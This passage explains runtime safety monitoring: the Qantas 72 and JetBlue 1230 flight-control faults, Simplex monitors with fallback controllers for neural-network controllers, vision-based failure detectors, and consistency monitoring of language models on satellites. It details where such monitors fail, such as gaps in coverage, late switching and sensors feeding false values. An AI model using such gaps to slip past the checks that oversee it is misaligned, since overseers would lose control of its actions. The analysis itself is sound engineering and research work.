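Handing control to another computer helps if the fault is inside the computer that loses control. Here the fault was in a sensor unit and in rules that all three primary computers followed, so each replacement could make the same mistake. Primary computer 3 was in control for about a second before the comparison of orders removed it, again because of the timing difference between its channels. The crew followed the instruction on their display and restarted it.

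Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, primary computer 2 commanded another. Airbus could reproduce this second pitch-down only with a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holds. The aircraft lost 400 feet, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

As with the Space Shuttle's voting scheme, the comparisons removed computers that were working as specified, while the faulty sensor unit stayed in service and kept sending spikes. The secondary computers had different hardware and software from the primary ones, but this did not help because a secondary computer that drives the elevators still follows commands from the primary computer acting as master.

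The handovers had the useful side effect of making the system revert to its simpler rules, because by 12:45:10 primary computers 1 and 2 could no longer control the elevators and primary computer 3 had shut down. The reversion removed the stall protection and the 4 degrees of elevator movement it could command. This happened during the second pitch-down, so the elevator moved only about 6 degrees. The ATSB expected the same reversion in any similar event, and concluded that more than two pitch-downs as large as the first were unlikely. The simpler rules acted as a fallback controller, but took over only during the second upset. The aircraft landed safely 47 minutes after the second pitch-down.

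The crew could have prevented both pitch-downs only by switching off the air data from unit 1. They had two minutes to do this but received no message to do so. Instead, they got false stall and overspeed warnings, repeated chimes, and more messages than they could work through. The ATSB thought the important problem was the missing message, not the number of unnecessary ones.

Two other flights show that the right instruction helped a crew respond much faster. The same sensor unit had failed in the same way in September 2006, and that crew took 30 minutes to switch it off, though the spikes did not affect the flight path. When another unit failed on a different Qantas A330 in December 2008, Airbus had already issued a procedure for this failure, and the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds.

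### How the flaw got through testing

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another problem. The first version of the rules came from the A320 and had no hold. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right briefly gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus then redesigned the rules and added the 1.2-second hold.

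The safety assessment of the new version listed the event that later happened, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. It gave only one cause, simultaneous false data from two sensor units, and put the chance of this below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the rules could handle them. As with satellite navigation, the risk calculation covered only the faults that had been listed.

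Testing had a similar limit. Airbus engineers wrote the requirements in a graphical language with precisely defined symbols, and tools could use them to generate much of the flight software and the code for early simulations. This gives programmers fewer chances to misread a requirement, but a mistaken requirement ends up in both the aircraft and the simulator. The simulator could still have exposed the flaw if someone had tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but nobody had a reason to try this because neither Airbus nor the manufacturer of the sensor units had seen that pattern of failure. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the rules, especially where one mode changes to another.

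The ATSB also listed extra checks that, in hindsight, could have stopped or reduced the pitch-down, such as a limit on each sensor's range or rate of change. Another was a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. These angles are roughly equal in steady, level flight, so an angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean that the nose was pointing steeply upwards, and the two healthy sensor units would have shown that it was not. Because this check is based on physics, it could have rejected a value on which both channels agreed. However, the ATSB noted that designers have to weigh each extra check against the errors it may introduce.

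### One upset in 28 million hours

By the end of 2009, A330s and the closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and flight 72 was the only known case in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path. Regulators allowed up to one event per 10 million hours for effects this serious, so the aircraft met the requirement even with the flaw.

Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one event per billion hours. If the true rate had been exactly one per billion, the chance of seeing any event in 28 million hours would have been under 3%. The flaw had been present since the first aircraft entered service, and the years without an upset were weak evidence that the rules were right. Those years passed without an upset mostly because the sensor units failed in this way only three times in 128 million hours of operation.

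Airbus has since removed the hold. The new software still averages sensors 1 and 2 but has more checks on whether the three values agree (ATSB 2011). It also checks each value for oscillation and rejects the unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, and European regulators had certified the new software for all but one A330 and A340 model by the end of 2011.

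### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the investigation. According to its factual account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft was in smooth air and clear weather and lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

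Early reports pointed to one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In its report to the US regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue recorded a pitch fault in ELAC 2, said that the autopilot had stayed on, and named ELAC 2 as the cause. The airline replaced the computer. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA), relying on early information from the US authorities, says in a short notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover".

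On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to remove software version L104 from the affected computers and return to the previous version, L103+. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day with an emergency directive, which required the change before an aircraft's next flight with passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later issued its own directive. Both regulators were worried that, in the worst case, the elevator could move strongly enough to break the aircraft's structure. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, at an estimated three hours of work each. Worldwide, about 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of them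 still needed the change.

In its account, the NTSB describes the investigation as ongoing, and no final report appears to have come out by early December 2026. The NTSB calls the design of the ELAC software only a "possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, still describes the assessment as preliminary. It still bans L104 but now accepts approved alternatives to L103+. The pitch-down, the injuries and the ban are established facts, but L104's role is a suspicion, which regulators considered strong enough to act on.

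### The radiation explanation

When Airbus (2025) announced the software change, it said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can do this by striking a chip and changing a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse.

However, solar radiation was not intense on 30 October. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* used measurements to show that space weather was unusually quiet that day and in the preceding week. SIDC also found that no burst of solar protons was in progress, and considered a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more plausible cause. Cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time, so one could have hit the computer on a quiet day. Airbus's statement is consistent with this if it describes a weakness in the computer and not the space weather during the flight.

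By SIDC's account, Airbus arrived at a particle strike by elimination. It tried various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all the others. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Airbus having thought of every scenario, which it had not managed to do for the A330. The ATSB was more cautious about the sensor unit on flight 72. It found every other trigger it examined unlikely, yet said there was too little evidence to decide whether a particle was involved. (SIDC's article says that the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely in that case, which is not what the ATSB concluded.)

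It is also unclear why a software update would make a computer more vulnerable to particles. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) pointed out that software can make a computer more resilient to the effects of particles but could hardly make it less resilient, except by leaving out protection that the previous version had. Ladkin also wondered whether new software might accept a wider range of sensor values, giving a corrupted value more ways to affect the program.

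A second channel should also be good at catching a particle strike. The strike changes data in one channel at random, so the other should compute a different result, unlike on flight 72, where both channels followed the same mistaken rule. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) guesses that this failed because L104 added functions that the other channel did not cross-check, and because the software had too little protection of its own. On the Airbus A380 landing gear system, for example, Daniels and colleagues protected critical data by storing three copies, so that the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. If the guess about L104 is right, the monitoring had a gap in coverage, and the remedy would be to extend the cross-check to the new functions.

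The few published details are also consistent with a monitor that worked but was too slow. On the A330, a pitch fault means that the monitor channel has found the elevators out of position. If the message from ELAC 2 means the same on the A320, the monitor did detect a problem, and the aircraft may have pitched down before or during the switch to the other computer. In that case, extending the cross-check would not be enough, and Airbus would have to shorten the time to alert or make the handover smoother. The NTSB's account does not give the order in which the elevators moved, the fault appeared and the computers switched. That order would help to distinguish between these explanations.

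## A safety monitor that can take over from a neural-network controller

Airbus can check a flight control computer with a second channel because two teams can program the same calculation from one specification. A neural network has no such specification, since its behaviour comes from training. Engineers could train a second network and compare the two, but a disagreement would be weak evidence of a fault because there is often more than one good way to steer round an obstacle.

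In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks whether a simpler fallback controller could still keep the system safe if the main controller's command turned out to be wrong. The monitor doesn't have to determine whether the command is right. Designers can make the main controller as complicated as they like, because they have to verify only the monitor and the fallback controller, which are small enough to analyse.

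The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the idea in the 1990s for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. Engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which applies it to teams of AI agents.

### The switching rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint. An admissible state is also recoverable if the fallback controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. If a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed, its state is admissible, since it has not hit anything, but not recoverable.

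Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the current state and T the time until the monitor's next check. Let Reach(x, T) be the set of all states that the system could pass through in that time with the main controller in charge. The rule is:

keep the main controller only if Reach(x, T) ⊆ R; otherwise switch to the fallback.

Suppose the system is in R at one check. If the main controller stays in charge, the rule ensures that the system is still in R at the next check. If the fallback takes over, the system stays in R by definition. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it. The only assumption about the main controller is a limit on what its commands can physically do within T. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the monitor and the fallback must also run correctly.

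A switch means that the margin has run out, not necessarily that the main controller is faulty. The main controller may have been about to brake anyway, which would make the switch a false alarm. Such a false alarm has fairly minor consequences, because the main controller can get control back afterwards.

### A braking example

Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second. The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the main controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² at most. With speed v and distance d to the wall, the cart is recoverable if it has room to stop:

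d ≥ v² / 10.

At 10 m/s this is 10 metres. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The cart then covers vT + T² metres and reaches a speed of v + 2T, so the monitor should leave the main controller in charge only if

d ≥ vT + T² + (v + 2T)² / 10.

| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Braking distance after it | Fallback takes over at |
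|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.0 m | 10.4 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.3 m | 12.1 m | 17.4 m |
| 1 s | 11.0 m | 14.4 m | 25.4 m |

A slower check is still safe if the rule accounts for the delay, but the fallback then takes over from the cart's main controller 14 metres earlier. The monitor can recover some of that distance by using the main controller's command. If the command is to hold the speed steady for the next second, the fallback doesn't need to take over until 20 metres.

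Checking only the current state is dangerous because the monitor may take over too late. A monitor that compares d with 10 metres every 0.1 seconds leaves the main controller in charge at exactly 10 metres. By the next check, the cart could be 9 metres away and doing 10.2 m/s, and it would hit the wall at nearly 4 m/s even under full braking. If the checks were a second apart, the cart could hit the wall before the next one.

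If the monitor handed control back as soon as the main controller became acceptable again, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which can destabilise a system that either would keep stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore makes the fallback controller keep control for a minimum time.

For most machines, nobody can calculate R exactly, so engineers use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable. The smaller this region is, the more often the monitor interrupts a controller that was doing well. Calculating the reachable states during operation allows a larger region, but may take longer than the time between checks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) splits the work for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The researchers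 computed many small regions in advance, each for a different set of conditions, and the monitor combined the relevant ones as the robot drove. On the physical robot, the monitor protected a controller trained by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which was less than 10% of the control period.

### Two domains on one computer

The monitor can't take over if a crash in the neural network's software stops the monitor too. Neural networks usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which can be slow at unpredictable moments and give attackers many ways to break in. Running the monitor on a second computer would separate it from this software, but small robots often lack the space and power for one.

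*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes a system from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa that runs a neural-network controller and its safety monitor on one chip. The system uses a hypervisor called CLARE, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between two virtual machines. The "rich domain" runs the neural network on Linux. The "safe domain" runs the monitor and the fallback controller, reads the sensors they need and drives the motors.

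The hypervisor gives each domain its own processor cores, memory and devices, so a fault in the rich domain cannot overwrite the monitor. It also reserves cache and memory bandwidth, which stops a busy network from slowing the monitor down. The network has no connection to the motors and can only write its command to shared memory, where the safe domain reads it and may ignore it. CLARE can also shut down a domain that behaves abnormally and restore it from a backup, though the experiments did not test this.

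This separation is weaker than on an Airbus. If the chip or its power supply fails, the monitor fails along with the controller. Both domains also depend on the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors disclose ties to Accelerat, the company that sells the hypervisor.

### A pendulum and a rover

The first test used a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by turning the arm. A simple linear controller can do this and served as the fallback, so the neural network was needed only to test the architecture. The network had 769 parameters and had learned the task in simulation.

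The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. From these four numbers, the monitor computes an instability index,

s = xᵀPx,

where the matrix P defines the largest ellipsoid that the team could fit inside the recoverable region. At s = 0 the pole is balanced, and at s = 1 it is at the edge of the ellipsoid. The network keeps control while s is below 1. Once s passes 1, the fallback takes over and keeps control until s drops below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are fresh, since a late command can be as harmful as a wrong one.

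When someone gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. Computing the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. The whole loop, including the network, took up to 3.976 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, against a deadline of 4 milliseconds. That margin is under 1%, and cases the team didn't measure could take longer.

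The pendulum's monitor checks only the current state, not the states reachable before the next check, which is the same shortcut that failed in the braking example. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that stability requires a one-step prediction. They left it out because time was tight and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they say the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated starts along the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and the fallback never failed. The safety margin and these tests are decent evidence that the pendulum can be recovered, but they don't prove it.

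The second test used a small rover that had to drive down a 20-metre corridor with two turns. The network steered using distances measured by a lidar, a type of laser scanner. The team set three zones by experiment instead of calculating a recoverable region, because the wheels slipped on the floor. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback first limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover.

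The rover passed each test that the team describes:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive at a wall near the top speed of about 3 m/s | Slowed through the zones and stopped before the wall |
| A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | Stop triggered within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds |
| Network's commands doubled, to imitate an attacker | Speed limited in the turns; rover weaved but finished the course |

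The team recorded no false alarms or missed faults, but did too few runs to estimate a failure rate. They kept the side zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. They justify this partly on the grounds that the network can't command more than 1 m/s. This weakens the safety argument because it relies on the untrusted controller, and the limit no longer held in the test with doubled commands.

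After a full stop, the network stays disconnected until a human operator acknowledges the stop.

### The taxiing aircraft

An earlier study, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), dealt with a harder case, in which the monitor's only input is a camera image. It used a flight simulator in which a small aircraft taxied along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network called TaxiNet used images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple formula turned these estimates into steering.

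To train a monitor, the team needed images labelled as safe or unsafe. They labelled each image by what would happen next, using a method that Chakraborty and Bansal developed in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). They did not label images by the size of the error in TaxiNet's estimate, because large errors were sometimes harmless and small ones sometimes grew until the aircraft left the runway.

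This method starts with a grid of about a million combinations of position and heading. For each one, the simulator rendered the camera image and TaxiNet produced its estimates, which gave the steering command at that point. The team could then compute, for every starting state x,

V(x) = the minimum of ℓ(x(τ)) over 0 ≤ τ ≤ 8 seconds,

where x(τ) is the aircraft's state after τ seconds and ℓ is its distance from the edge of the runway, which becomes negative once the aircraft is off it. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft reaches the edge within 8 seconds, so the image from that starting state counts as unsafe. The team did this for three runways, two times of day and two types of cloud cover, and took 20,000 images from each of the 12 combinations.

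They used these 240,000 images to retrain an existing image classifier, which took about an hour. They then tested it at a new time of day, on the same three runways and two new ones, where it caught between 90% and 97% of the unsafe images. It had learned some of the causes of failure without anyone pointing them out. For example, it flagged markings that TaxiNet mistook for the centreline.

The fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image. In one test case, the aircraft left the runway from 18.24% of starting states with the fallback, compared with 25.75% without it, a relative reduction of 29%. Many of the starting states put the aircraft near the edge and pointing off the runway, so these figures are not failure rates in normal taxiing. From some of those states, the aircraft would leave the runway even with a perfect estimate of its position.

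The fallback also slowed the aircraft gradually. At the system's 25 images per second, stopping from 5 m/s would take about 20 seconds. Some of the improvement may therefore come from delaying failures beyond the 8 seconds that the analysis considers, since a slower aircraft covers less ground in that time.

This design has the three parts of Simplex but not its guarantee. The monitor is itself a neural network that predicts whether the main controller will fail, not whether the fallback can still recover, so an alarm can come too late to stop. The monitor was least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where two images can look almost identical. It also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines because none of the training runways had any.

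### Better detectors and insufficient fallbacks

The same team improved the result a year later in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), reducing the unsafe share from 25.75% to 14.83% with a similar slow-down fallback. They also tried a fallback that steered by GPS when the monitor flagged an image, and retrained TaxiNet on the failures they had found.

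Their monitor came with a statistical guarantee. They used unsafe images that were not used to train the classifier to set a threshold that should catch at least 99.5% of such images. This meant the monitor had to flag any image to which the classifier assigned even a 2% chance of being unsafe.

The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On the new runway at Newark in clear weather, the monitor caught 98.1% of unsafe images, so it missed almost four times as many as the target allowed. In San Francisco it caught 99.9%, but misjudged around 30% of all images, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. Resetting the threshold with images from the new runways brought the average detection rate back to 99.5%. However, this requires knowing which of those images are unsafe, which an aircraft arriving at an unfamiliar airport would not.

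Research on landing by camera shows the same trade-off. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors on images with simulated fog, blur and changes in brightness. Under the strongest change in brightness, the network's output was hazardous for 60.5% of images. A monitor that rejects images unlike the training data removed the whole hazard, but it rejected every image, including the 39.5% for which the output was not hazardous. A second type of monitor needlessly rejected only about 10% of images but left two thirds of the hazard.

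A network's own estimate of its uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for a safety monitor. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that this estimate can be wrong in unusual conditions, causing the network to misguide the aircraft with high confidence. The system therefore adds a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation.

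Better detection doesn't help if the fallback can't recover the system. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated drives that failed despite a monitor. In all 30, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the drive, often because of dense traffic. By the Simplex rule, the monitor should have switched while the fallback could still succeed, but that point is hard to determine in traffic. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) instead design fallback controllers that recover within a deadline from as large a region of states as possible. Their method relies on linear equations for the system, which engineers can write for many machines but not for a busy road.

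### Pursuing the wrong goal safely

Even a perfect Simplex monitor enforces only the safety condition that someone wrote down. The rover's condition is about distance to obstacles, so the rover could drive down the wrong corridor without triggering the monitor. A Simplex monitor would not have caught the missing command on Deep Space One either, because the spacecraft was in no danger while its engine kept running.

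Adding the goal to the condition is difficult. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call this the "specification bottleneck" in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. An instruction such as "select a safe landing site" becomes precise only once someone has specified the context, the exceptions and the acceptable uncertainty. Engineers would have less need for a learned controller if they could specify the right action for every situation.

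Zheng and colleagues nevertheless recommend Simplex for machines that use large general-purpose AI models, because it separates what a model can do from what it is allowed to do. The model can output any command, but its commands reach the motors only while the safety conditions hold. This is valuable when the worst outcomes, such as a collision, are easy to define, but it protects much less when the harm comes from the choice of task.

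A monitor is also limited to what its inputs represent. If the perception software leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, a monitor that works from that description will approve a path through the pedestrian. Some designs add the network's internal activations to the monitor's inputs, an option the Pisa group mentions but did not test.

### The need for true measurements

The switching rule assumes that the current state x is known, but a real monitor has to estimate it from sensors. Suppose the cart's distance sensor reads 2 metres too high. When it reads 11.5 metres, the wall is only 9.5 metres away and the cart needs 10 metres to stop, but a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds still leaves the main controller in charge. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 2 metres, they can add 2 metres to the switching distance. The problem is harder when a sensor's error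 can be any size and nobody has identified the sensor as faulty.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves when a monitor can keep a system safe despite false measurements. Suppose that up to q measurement channels may be false in any way, and that the others have no noise. A monitor that interrupts the main controller only when necessary can keep the system safe if and only if the measurements would still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q channels were removed. For example, if all the sensors measure the same distance and one may be false, at least three are needed so that the two true ones can outvote the false one.

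If the condition fails, any monitor that relies on those channels will either interrupt some safe systems or miss some unsafe ones, however much computing power it has. Random sensor errors are easier to handle because engineers can measure how often they occur and calculate the resulting risk.

The condition is easier to meet because the monitor needs only the quantity that decides safety, not the full state. Channels that nothing outside can influence also help. If those channels determine the state by themselves, the monitor can tolerate all the others being false at once. In Al-Eryani's example of a mobile phone network, three such channels raised the number of false channels that the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

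The Pisa rover follows part of this advice, since its monitor uses only the lidar, which the network's domain can't access. This prevents the network from corrupting the readings, but the lidar can still fail. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. A monitor with enough good sensors must also combine their readings correctly, which the computers on Qantas flight 72 failed to do.

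## Monitoring a language model on a satellite by its answers alone

The Pisa rover's monitor works from lidar readings that the neural network cannot alter. A monitor for a language model may have no such independent data, because the model often describes a situation that no other component on board has assessed. Designers can limit what the model can change, or look for signs of trouble in its answers. Alejandro Mousist, an engineer at the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, has tried both approaches.

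### One adjustable number on the space station

*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes a September 2025 experiment on a computer attached to the outside of the International Space Station. Fifteen of its 16 processor cores ran a heavy artificial workload. The aim was to maximize their work without any temperature sensor exceeding 57°C. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) set the speed of these cores and switched them on and off. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters ran on the sixteenth core and supervised the controller.

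The language model could change only α, a number that sets how much the controller experiments with new actions instead of repeating ones that have worked. It could not control the cores or change the temperature limit. It received short summaries of how long the controller had kept the temperature below the limit, how much of that time was within one degree of the limit, and how fast the temperature was changing. It then had to use one of a few fixed tools, which set α high, medium or low, left it alone, or reset it. The controller kept running while the model worked on an answer, which was necessary because some answers took more than eight minutes.

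The main measure was how often the temperature passed the limit:

| Test | Time covered by each summary | Violations, controller alone | Violations with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, first 4 hours | 60 minutes | 39 | 16 |
| Ground, 24 hours | 60 minutes | 89 | 51 |
| Space station | 15 minutes | 66 | 82 |
| Space station | 90 minutes | 66 | 22 |

The laboratory warmed and cooled slowly, so the model's advice was still relevant when it arrived. The station circles the Earth every 90 minutes and spends about half of each orbit in sunlight. With 15-minute summaries, the sun could rise or set before the model answered, and some advice to experiment arrived when caution was needed. With 90-minute summaries, the model used the summary of one orbit to choose a setting for the next orbit, when conditions were usually similar. Average processor use rose from 40% to 48% with the 90-minute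 summaries but fell to 23% with the 15-minute ones.

The number of violations varied a lot between runs. The gap between 66 and 82 is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, so the 15-minute advice may have done no harm. The fall to 22 is harder to attribute to chance.

Nothing on board checked whether the model's choice of α was sensible. Because the model's authority was narrow, a bad choice could only make the controller experiment too much or too little. The temperature sensors then measured the result, and the model received the controller's performance in the next summary.

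### Six requests for one image

Satellites have since used language models for tasks whose results are harder to measure. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports on NAVI-Orbital, software that uses Google's Gemma 3 model to describe images aboard the satellite YAM-9. In ground tests, the software chose the right category for 88.2% of 7,960 images. By July 2026 it had processed only two live captures in orbit.

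Google's Suncatcher satellite, launched in October 2026, runs the newer Gemma 4. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that radiation can corrupt a chip's data without warning, although Google's ground tests suggested that this matters less for running models than for training them. If a satellite uses a wrong description to decide what to photograph next, no sensor on board detects the mistake.

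The simplest check would be to have the model state its confidence. In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten simulated mission anomalies, each with a fixed list of possible actions. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose correctly in 80% of cases. But stated confidence averaged 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones, so it was nearly useless for telling them apart. In one case, the clock on a small probe had drifted. Llama stated 92% confidence that the probe should correct it at once, although the eight-minute correction would have lost more than it gained.

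*Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) proposes a different check, the Attribute Reliability Monitor (ARM). ARM sends the model several differently worded requests for the same information and measures how much the answers disagree. It has no access to the model's activations, the model's confidence or the true content of an image.

ARM keeps a separate record for each attribute, or kind of fact, that the model reports. An agent looking for lakes could therefore keep using the model's figures for water after ARM had disabled its figures for snow. ARM only assesses the attributes, and the agent's designers decide what happens after an alarm, such as switching to another model or asking for more verification.

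To test the idea, Mousist built a small vision-language model that reads thermal infrared images from the Landsat 8 satellite. For each image, the model estimates the fraction covered by each of six classes: water, land, clouds, ice or snow, cloud shadow, and cloud shadow over water. ARM sends six differently worded requests per image. One reads "Summarize the scene depicted in this image as a whole", and another asks for the coverage of each class and the leading class. All six require the same fractions in the same format. The model runs without randomness, so any differences between its answers for the same image come from the wording.

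For each attribute, the disagreement is

e = √[ (1/15) × Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ)² ],

where pᵢ is the fraction that the model reports in response to request i, and the sum covers all 15 pairs of answers. Suppose five answers put land at 40% and one puts it at 60%. Five pairs differ by 0.2 and the other ten agree, so e = √(5 × 0.04 / 15), which is about 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points.

If all six answers are 60%, e is zero whether the true figure is 60% or 40%, because an error that affects every answer equally cancels in the subtraction. The same happens when two navigation instruments have an equal offset and one reading is subtracted from the other.

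ARM also needs six answers for every image. The language model on the space station was about the same size as this one and took at least 40 seconds per answer on its single core, so six answers would take at least four minutes. Mousist tested ARM on archived images, so nobody yet knows how fast it would run in orbit. Power may also limit it. The Suncatcher satellite, for example, can run only one of its four AI chips at a time, for about 20 minutes.

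### Adding up small disagreements

Mixed answers about one image mean little, since some scenes are simply hard to describe. ARM therefore looks for a lasting increase, using a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a statistical method from the 1950s. It starts by measuring the average and standard deviation of e on clean images. For each later image t, it computes z(t), the number of standard deviations by which e exceeds that average, and updates a running total:

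S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

The total S starts at 0, and k is 0.25. ARM raises an alarm when S passes a threshold of about 14.54. On clean images, z averages zero, so subtracting k pulls S back towards zero between occasional high values of z.

If the total S starts at zero and z stays at 1.25, each image adds 1 to S and the alarm comes on the fifteenth image. A steady z of 0.5 adds only 0.25 per image, so the alarm comes on the 59th. If z stays at 0.25 or below, the alarm never comes. A single image would need a z of nearly 15 to trigger the alarm alone. The method can therefore detect small changes that last, but it takes longer to raise the alarm.

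Mousist set the threshold with 2,000 simulations on clean images from the training set. Each simulation drew images from 15 scenes, went through them once to set the reference, then replayed them in the same order five times. In 95% of the simulations, S stayed at or below 14.54 for every attribute, so the intended chance of any false alarm is 5%.

That figure applies only to a satellite that keeps seeing the same images. The model always gives the same answers to the same image, so the average z in each replay is zero by construction. A real satellite passes over new ground, and if disagreement on the scenes there averages half a standard deviation above the reference average, ARM will raise an alarm on about the 59th image, even if the camera works and the model is as accurate as before.

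ARM also leaves S unchanged when any of the six answers is not in the required format. This affected only two images in each of Mousist's tests. But if the model produced only garbled text, S would never rise, and a separate format check would have to detect the failure.

### Striped and blurred images

Mousist tested ARM with two kinds of image damage. Banding adds vertical stripes like those caused by unevenly calibrated detectors, and blur removes fine detail. In each test, the model processed 135 clean images and then the same images at five increasing levels of damage, while ARM kept its running totals throughout. When ARM first raised an alarm for an attribute, the test system permanently disabled that attribute. Mousist separately measured the model's error, the average gap in percentage points between the reported coverage and the true coverage, using true values that ARM never received.

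The results for banding were as follows. Its strength is a multiple of the typical variation in a clean image and reached 0.5:

| Attribute | Error on clean images | Error at strongest banding | Strength at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.03 | 5.64 | No alarm |
| Clouds | 12.82 | 14.99 | No alarm |
| Ice/snow | 2.68 | 20.31 | 0.2 |
| Land | 18.34 | 25.06 | 0.4 |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 | 6.53 | 0.5 |
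| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 | 0.66 | No alarm |

ARM caught the most serious failure, a more than sevenfold rise in the error for ice/snow, and disabled that attribute at the second level of banding. The model had become less accurate on all three attributes that ARM disabled. However, ARM left clouds enabled while their error rose from 12.82 to 14.99 points, because the model's answers about them did not diverge enough to trigger an alarm.

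The widest blur was 4 pixels:

| Attribute | Error on clean images | Error at strongest blur | Blur at alarm, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.03 | 9.74 | 0.5 |
| Clouds | 12.82 | 13.41 | 1 |
| Ice/snow | 2.68 | 2.45 | 0.5 |
| Land | 18.34 | 19.85 | 2 |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 | 5.32 | 2 |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 | 0.70 | No alarm |

Here ARM made the opposite mistake with ice/snow. It disabled the attribute at the mildest blur, yet the error at the strongest blur was 2.45 points, slightly lower than the 2.68 on clean images. Mousist does not report the error at blur levels between clean images and the strongest blur, so it may have been higher when ARM disabled the attribute. Even so, the answers came to disagree more during the test and were no less accurate at the end.

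The size of the disagreement was also a poor guide to the size of the error. ARM disabled the clouds attribute under blur, where its error rose by 0.59 points, but not under banding, where its error rose by 2.17 points. Land had the largest error of any attribute on clean images, more than 18 points, but ARM started with land enabled because ARM responds only to increases in disagreement.

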